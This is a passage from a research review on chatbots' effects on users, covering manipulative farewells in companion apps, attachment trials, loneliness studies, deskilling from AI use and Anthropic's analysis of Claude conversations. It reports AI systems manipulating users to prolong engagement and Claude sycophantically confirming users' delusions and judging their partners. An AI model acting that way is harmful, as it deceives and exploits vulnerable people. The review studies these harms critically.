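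The researchers then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In May 2025, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a companion chatbot running on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment in June, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

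| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

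The paper reports that manipulative replies raised engagement by "up to 14×", although the published averages for messages give nearly 16×. Both multiples are large mainly because people who received an ordinary farewell sent almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds and about three messages. Some of this extra engagement was almost automatic, since people naturally ask what the "one more thing" is when told there is one.

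The hint seems to have kept people talking through curiosity rather than enjoyment. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared it with an ordinary farewell after 15 minutes of conversation. People who received the hint rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for the others, but both groups expected about the same enjoyment from continuing (57 with the hint and 58 without). In the first experiment, anger partly explained why people answered the other manipulative replies. It was associated with more messages but not more time, presumably because people wrote back briefly to complain. Guilt explained none of the effect, though it might matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for months.

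Many people were also polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had answered a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they were leaving in 75% of these conversations and were polite in 43%. One participant, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, suggested talking again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

The hint was the most effective reply and the only one that did not clearly increase complaints or any other risk to the company. A company that tracked only customer anger would remove less effective replies before it removed the hint. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, which suggests that it works without an emotional bond. Minutes of use are a poor measure of attachment because an app can delay people who feel nothing for it.

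### A month with a friendlier or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues studied attachment more directly by varying how relationship-seeking a chatbot was while keeping the underlying model the same. They did this with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations, because users can partly override a system prompt by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and about 16,000 training examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a more detached one. From these they learned a second list of numbers, v. Adding v to the model's numbers at one layer made the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it made the detached reply more likely:

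new numbers = old numbers + λ × v

The multiplier λ sets how friendly the model is. At 0 it behaves normally, at 1 it is very friendly, and at −1 it is cold and formal. In simulated tests, requests to change style shifted prompt-steered models about 4 points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the vector-steered model less than 0.25 points.

In the main trial, between April and June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the chatbot (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and returned about a month later. Because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-conversation study,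 comparisons between the two studies are less reliable than comparisons within either.

The table compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sad that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
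| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Wanted its help between sessions, or used its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Believed that AI is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

Slightly more than half of the fall in the friendly versions' lead, from 11 points to 4, happened because people came to like the cold versions more, and the rest because they came to like the friendly ones less. Preference training could miss this change because it usually relies on ratings of single conversations. A developer that collected ratings only on the first day would see the friendly versions' lead at its largest and could easily conclude that users want more friendliness.

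Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest when the chatbot was moderately friendly (λ = 0.5). They were lower at λ = 1, where its displays of emotion may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, which they note is close to the dose with the largest effects. However, they tested only five doses, so the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and newer models may have moved past it.

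The vector also raised scores on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its friendlier versions probably also agreed with people more. So the results show what happens when a chatbot becomes friendlier in the way models usually do, but they don't separate the effect of simulated feeling from that of flattery.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

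Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it or keep doing it. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other, as when someone keeps scrolling through a feed that no longer interests them. In severe addiction, people want something badly even though it gives them little pleasure and does them serious harm.

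Kirk and colleagues argue that a mild version of this separation developed in their trial. The friendly chatbots became less engaging over time, while sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased for everyone, and faster with the friendly versions. This would not be worrying on its own, because excitement also fades in a good marriage while attachment deepens. But as participants became more attached, they also felt less understood by the chatbot, and this feeling too changed faster with the friendly versions.

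The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than it first appears because the increase in sadness came mainly from the final week. Every Friday, participants rated the same statement, that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week, but on the last Friday they were about to lose the chatbot altogether. The increase may show how people react to an ending more than it shows a steady increase in wanting. The 6-point difference between the friendly and cold versions does not have this problem, since both groups faced the same ending.

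The researchers also found that attachment rose while liking fell in 23% of individual participants, a pattern they call a signal of "dependency formation". They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The difference is about 4 percentage points, so most people with the pattern would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The estimate was one more in every 11 when the comparison was between people who had a friendly chatbot and discussed emotional matters with it, and people who had neither.

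A person can show this pattern without being dependent. The pattern is defined by the direction of two trends, so someone whose sadness rose from very low to fairly low could show it without suffering. Conversations of five to ten minutes a day also leave plenty of time for friends, so the trial is better seen as evidence about how attachment begins.

It also shows that the attachment brought no measurable lasting benefit. People felt slightly better just after talking to the friendly versions than after talking to the cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups did not differ detectably in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connections). The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an average difference larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation, though some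 people may have gained and others lost.

People who discussed their emotions for a month ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was about the same as people who had only one conversation, while the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than a direct harm, though the comparison with the one-conversation group was not randomised. The result is surprising because the people who talked about their problems should have been the ones to benefit from a sympathetic listener.

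### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

In another four-week study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The revised paper reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these, although the conversations differed.

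The trial's results are some evidence that an expressive voice does not by itself make people dependent within a month. But the trial combined three modes with three kinds of conversation, leaving only about 109 people per combination, so it could have missed modest effects. Everyone also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. This finding attracts more attention, but it does not show that heavy use harmed them. If a chatbot had no effect on loneliness, but lonely people used it for 20 minutes a day and others used it for five, the heavy users would still be lonelier after four weeks because they were lonelier to begin with. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not account for later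 events. An illness in the second week, for example, could keep someone at home, make them lonelier and give them more time to chat.

Loneliness and chatbot use may also each increase the other. In a year-long study by Folk and Dunn, reported by PsyPost, loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and chatbot use seemed to deepen loneliness. But in another of their analyses, heavier use did not predict weaker social connection later. Folk and Dunn call their work exploratory and urge caution, since they too only observed what people chose to do.

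In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt a stronger social attraction to it also scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The cause is unclear, but this pattern might help a company decide whom to check on. It wouldn't justify limiting everyone's time with the chatbot, because a limit helps only if the time spent causes the harm, and the chatbot may be slightly helping some lonely people through a bad month.

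### Do companions ease loneliness?

Some trials suggest that chatbots can reduce loneliness. In De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers attribute the reduction in loneliness to feeling heard. In autumn 2024, another trial randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to the Flourish app or a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported less loneliness and felt closer to their community.

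*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who were given a chatbot in a New York pilot programme. People often join such a programme when they are feeling worse than usual, so some would have improved anyway. But an older person who rarely leaves home may have no better alternative on a given evening, and even modest relief would be worth having. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told Fortune that a chatbot can't replace the richness of human relationships, "but it's not nothing".

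Comparing an app with a waiting list shows whether the app is better than no help, but people given the app know that they received something and may expect to feel better. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% in those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

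The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people also need to give support, and UBC reports that students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Either way, the result is stronger evidence against the idea that chatbots can replace people than against the idea that they can help someone who has nobody to text.

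In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that the first group enjoyed their conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also spent less time with friends and family and ate more dinners alone.

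This result comes from random assignment, so it cannot be explained by lonelier people choosing to chat more, as the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial could be. Participants also used current products, which makes the trial more relevant to today's chatbots than experiments with GPT-4. However, a trial of this size can detect changes too small for anyone to notice in daily life, and the abstract's phrase "consistently adverse" describes only the direction of the effects.

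It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. Participants in the French trial had to have a personal conversation every day whether or not they wanted one, and talking about themselves that often may have drawn their attention to whatever was missing in their lives. Louis Fréget told Fortune that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making a person less inclined to call somebody. The British trial is consistent with this, since people who discussed emotional matters did slightly worse than those who argued about policy with the same chatbots. If the French trial had included a third group that wrote a private diary every day, it would have helped separate the effect of AI from the effect of dwelling on one's problems.

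Even so, rumination does not rule out displacement. Someone who spends an evening talking to a chatbot has less time to see friends, and may feel less need to after unburdening themselves. Petrova's *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (2026) describes research by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria that found this kind of trade-off. In one experiment, 167 university students read about a conversation with a chatbot that either showed emotional understanding or gave standard, robotic answers. Those who imagined the understanding chatbot reported better psychological wellbeing but less inclination towards face-to-face relationships. In a second experiment, with 350 students, the trade-off was stronger when they imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality.

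The conversations in those experiments were imaginary, so they show what students expect a companion to do to them, not whether anyone lost touch with a friend. The dinners alone in the French trial are much better evidence of displacement, although they too were self-reported. Mood also differed between the two studies, improving in the imagined conversations and worsening over the French participants' month. If companions comfort people at first but worsen their mood over time, that would explain both results and fit the fading improvement in mood that Kirk and colleagues observed.

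The trials suggest that an app designed for wellbeing may help students who would otherwise get no support, but that confiding in a general-purpose chatbot every day may leave an average adult slightly worse off. A useful sign of how a chatbot is affecting a particular person is whether they feel more or less like ringing a friend after the conversation.

### When a companion changes or disappears

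Replika's users discovered how attached they were when the company removed the app's erotic roleplay feature. According to De Freitas and colleagues, users reported reactions resembling grief. For some, the companion they knew was gone even though the app still existed.

Accounts like these come from people who chose to speak up, so they can't show how many users felt this way or for how long. Grief alone also doesn't prove dependence. The evidence would be stronger if people were still distressed months later, or if they had let other relationships lapse while they had the companion and could not resume them.

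Kirk and colleagues observed a milder loss under controlled conditions. At the end of the month, participants could finish the study or spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. Those who did were sadder that the conversations were over, at 66 out of 100 compared with 36 for those who did not.

Part of this was surely good manners. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye to a chatbot they had only just met. On average, people said goodbye to friendly versions no more often than to cold ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. The chatbot had presumably answered their friendly gesture coldly.

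These participants had signed up for a four-week study. People who use a commercial companion usually have no end date in mind, and the company can change the companion's personality overnight for every user at once. If a company finds that a feature is harmful, removing it may cause the most distress to the users it was harming most, because they may also be the most attached to it.

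## When does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement and skill?

Relying on AI can harm people even if they aren't emotionally attached to it. It can lead them to make a worse immediate decision, keep them from learning something new, or weaken a skill they already have. Evidence for one of these effects doesn't show that the others occur.

### How advice can make people less accurate

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together. Alone, the person gets 80 right. The AI gets 90 right, and the questions it gets wrong are no harder for the person than the others.

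| What the person does with the advice | Correct when the AI is right (90 questions) | Correct when the AI is wrong (10 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Accepts all of it | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Accepts all the good advice and corrects half the errors | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Corrects half the errors but rejects a fifth of the good advice | 72 | 5 | 77 |

The person in the last row does worse than either the AI or the person would alone. The AI's good advice doesn't reduce their errors, because they reject it as often as they would have been wrong without it. On the ten cases the AI gets wrong, they also give up three correct answers to follow it.

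If the AI is right with probability a, and the person wrongly rejects a share u of its good advice and corrects a share c of its errors, then:

accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person corrects half of its wrong answers, checking beats accepting everything only if the person wrongly changes fewer than about 5.6% of its good answers, or one in 18. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the limit would be about one in 200. So as an AI improves, a person has to become much better at telling its good answers from its bad ones for their checking to raise average accuracy.

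Checking can still be worthwhile, because the formula counts all errors equally. Missing a dangerous drug interaction is far worse than needlessly avoiding a safe combination. The formula also works only when there is a correct answer, and there may not be one when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and to search less carefully for evidence against it. A pharmacist might follow a wrong recommendation from her software, or overlook a dangerous prescription because the software didn't flag it.

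Rare errors encourage people to stop checking an AI's answers. If each check takes two minutes and one answer in ten is wrong, someone who catches every error spends 20 minutes, on average, to find each one. If one answer in 200 is wrong, it takes nearly seven hours. Most people will stop checking long before that, and their experience will seem to justify it, since almost all the answers they didn't check were correct.

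Fluent writing makes it harder to tell which answers to check. A human adviser who doesn't know a subject well may hesitate or give a muddled explanation, but a language model can produce a falsehood as fluently as a fact. In the persuasion contests described earlier, participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader who made more inaccurate claims.

Expecting help may also make people look less carefully. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them search the bowel. That could be efficient, if the AI was drawing their attention to the right place. The paper also cites a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support, which is harder to explain as efficiency.

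Users' preferences are not a good guide to how much help they should have. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people often accepted AI text with few changes and preferred an automated assistant because it took less effort. Some interfaces are designed to interrupt this habit by having users give their own answer first.

### Do doctors lose the ability to find polyps?

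In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the system was introduced. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

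The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) considers this omission potentially important.

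The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. A randomised trial of the same system found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If the Polish doctors had only got worse at working without it, one would expect them to find adenomas in about 34% of examinations with it. They found them in 25.3%, which was lower than their rate before they started using the AI. Either the doctors had also got worse at examinations with the AI, or something about the patients or the workload had changed.

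The drop was also larger at the two centres with the highest initial rates, at about 12 and 8 points, than at the others, where the published counts imply drops of about 4 points and 1 point. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since more ordinary results tend to follow an unusually good three months.

If the loss of skill is real, it would affect how doctors interpret earlier trials of AI. After AI was introduced, detection was 2.9 points higher on days with it than on days without it, which suggests that the system helped. But detection on the AI days was 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstated the benefits of AI because AI had already made the doctors in their comparison groups less attentive. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

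A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

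| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, and they seem to have kept some of the gain afterwards. But this remaining gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, because some of those with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors hardly changed on average, with three getting better and three getting worse.

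This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. They also gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills. The inexperienced doctors had at least another year of practice in the meantime, which could have hidden a decline.

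Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to the AI marking the screen with a box may search less carefully on a day without it, but recover after giving it up permanently. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of ability, but missing an adenoma would have the same consequences for the patient.

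Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their unaided detection did not fall. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A better test would randomly assign doctors, instead of days, to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it.

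### Better practice, worse tests

People who are still learning may be at greater risk, because an AI can do the work that would have taught them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in mathematics lessons with nearly 1,000 high-school students. One group practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, another used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a third had no AI. All the students then took a test without AI.

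According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students who used an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. Those who used an AI tutor with safeguards solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as students without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper KQED covered, attributes the harm to students using GPT-4 as a "crutch".

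The guarded tutor prevented most of the harm, but it did not help students learn more, even though they more than doubled their correct answers in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were very successful. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

The main objection is that the experiment did not separate two possible causes of harm. Students may have learned less because they did less of the thinking, or because GPT-4 sometimes taught them something wrong. A current model would make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students might do even less of the thinking because they would have less reason to work anything out. The test also came soon after practice, so it could not measure the effect of using either chatbot for a year.

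### Programmers who let the AI write the code

Adults learning at work have a different incentive, because their employer wants the task done. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Both groups could search the web, and both then took a quiz without AI.

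The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught them a good deal.

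The AI group was not significantly faster. Everyone in it finished, though, while four people without AI ran out of time. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
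| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The random assignment supports only the comparison between having the assistant and not having it. People chose how to use the AI, so the table doesn't establish which approach is best. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have scored low because they were the ones struggling. The 86% is also the average of only two people.

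The strongest objection to that comparison is that participants had little reason to learn. They were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as possible, and most would probably never need Trio again. Someone who has to maintain the code for the next two years might ask more questions. Participants also took the quiz immediately afterward, so the study can't show whether the gap would last. But coding agents now write whole programs with much less human involvement than chatting with GPT-4o required, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from using them.

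Their pilot studies also show how hard it is to keep people from using AI. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens.

### Evidence from longer use

Other studies from 2026 suggest the same, though they had weaker designs or covered short periods. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of simulated AI help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. But people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

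*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice followed a pattern that the study associates with AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite contests. The contests ban AI, so the people who qualify may be those who use it to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practising. The study is observational, and people who were losing interest in programming might both improve more slowly and let AI do more of the work.

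Long-term evidence from education is similar. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an adaptive tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. The data reflect normal studying better than an hour-long experiment does, but much else in education changed over those years.

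*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the overall effect is still uncertain. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies have records of millions of people using AI, but these show the work people completed, not what they could do alone. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale, and the studies so far do not justify that claim.

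### What the brain scans of essay writers show

The most widely discussed study is also one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The researchers measured electrical activity at the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG). After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

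The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning activity at different points on the scalp was less closely linked. They also felt less ownership of their essays and were worse at quoting from them. Some of these differences remained in the fourth session, when they wrote without ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues called this lasting effect "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues estimate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) that such a design would need about 159 people. In the original study, the researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for running so many, so some differences could easily be due to chance. In the fourth session, people wrote on topics they had already covered, which makes it hard to separate the effect of changing tools from the effect of familiarity.

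Even if the results are accurate, they don't show that ChatGPT damages the brain or makes people less able to think. Weaker connectivity can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. People can also be expected to struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. The search-engine group quoted about as well as the group without tools, so using outside help did not by itself weaken memory. To find out whether people had become worse writers, researchers would have to compare the quality of essays each group later wrote alone.

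### Why not treat AI like a calculator?

People have given up many skills without regret. Few adults can do long division quickly, and most use the time they save for something better. By this reasoning, a programmer who never learns the Python library Trio is no worse off than an engineer who never learned to use a slide rule, and a lower score on a test taken without AI measures something that no longer matters.

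The argument is sound when the tool is reliable and almost always available. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and a rough estimate will often reveal when someone has pressed the wrong key. The Trio quiz may well have tested some knowledge that a programmer with a good assistant can do without. Shen and Tamkin partly accepted this. They left out questions that required people to write code, because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes.

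Losing a skill matters when people need it to check the AI. A language model's mistakes can be plausible, and recognising them often takes the same knowledge that the user has stopped practising. The most worrying of Shen and Tamkin's results is therefore that the group that used AI was worse at finding faults in code, since programmers are increasingly supposed to supervise code that an AI writes.

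Teams can also lose their shared understanding of their own software. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that some researchers now call this erosion "cognitive debt". Hiring a better programmer would not immediately solve the problem, because nobody could explain to them why the system works as it does.

The argument also fails when people must act without the AI. Suppose the person in the worked example stops practising, so that their accuracy alone falls from 80% to 60% and they catch a tenth of the AI's errors instead of half. Their accuracy with the AI falls only from 95% to 91%, which is still better than they ever managed alone, and an employer looking at the average might reasonably accept that. But when the system is down, they will get 20 more answers in every 100 wrong than they would have before they stopped practising, and nobody may have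 noticed the decline until then.

For some tasks, AI will probably keep improving until human checking does more harm than good, as defenders of the calculator argument can reply and the earlier calculation suggests. Even then, somebody must be able to establish that the AI is that good, and to notice if it gets worse after an update or with a new kind of patient. A single doctor can safely give up a skill if colleagues keep it, but a whole profession that gives it up can no longer test the AI or train anyone to replace it.

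The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* includes requirements for maintaining competence. A hospital could help doctors keep their skills by switching the AI off on some days, but the risk to patients would depend on the doctors' experience. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors found no fewer polyps without the AI, so they could practise unaided at little risk to patients. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it, so they would miss polyps in some patients while practising without it.

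## How common are these patterns in ordinary use, and who is most exposed?

Experiments show what chatbots can do to people under conditions that researchers choose. Measuring how often these effects occur in ordinary use requires records of everyday conversations, and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI have both published figures.

The more detailed study is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto. They analysed about 1.5 million randomly sampled consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of the conversations.

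### Rating conversations without reading them

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead her to think the site is scrubland, or press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't. She might also have it write her public comment, which might not express her view.

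A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers rated the potential for each kind of distortion. Reality distortion potential is the risk that a conversation gives someone false beliefs. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let the AI make moral judgements for them, and action distortion potential arises when they let it make decisions or take actions that depend on their values. Doctors have similar potential because they control both the prescription and the patient's understanding of it, but most do no harm with it.

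To protect privacy, the researchers used a tool called Clio, which has language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 rated these from "none" to "severe" on the three potentials, and on how vulnerable the user was and how much they were attached to the AI, relied on it to function or treated it as an authority. It then described the behaviour in the flagged conversations. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers to read.

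The ratings are rough. On 50 conversations that a person had also rated, Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. In a separate check, the first step wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

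### What the conversations contained

Opus 4.5 rated about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) as having severe reality distortion potential, and severe ratings for the other two kinds were even rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of abuse or a mental health crisis.

The rates were much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those on health and wellness and of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude but had fewer programmers among its users would therefore probably have a higher overall rate.

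Reality distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with users, and seldom from facts it invented. When users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, or believed that they were prophets, Claude endorsed this with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built further claims on each endorsement. Most of these conversations escalated, whereas people who wanted moral verdicts tended to return with the same sort of question. For instance, they asked whether they had been wrong in a quarrel, and Claude told them that their partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic", presumably having heard only one side.

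People who handed over actions often had Claude write their personal messages. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seemed to send these with little or no change. A few people treated Claude as an authority over their whole lives, calling it "Master" and asking permission for everyday decisions, but more treated it as a mentor or expert. The rating model included the second-largest group in this category by mistake, since those users had told Claude to call *them* master.

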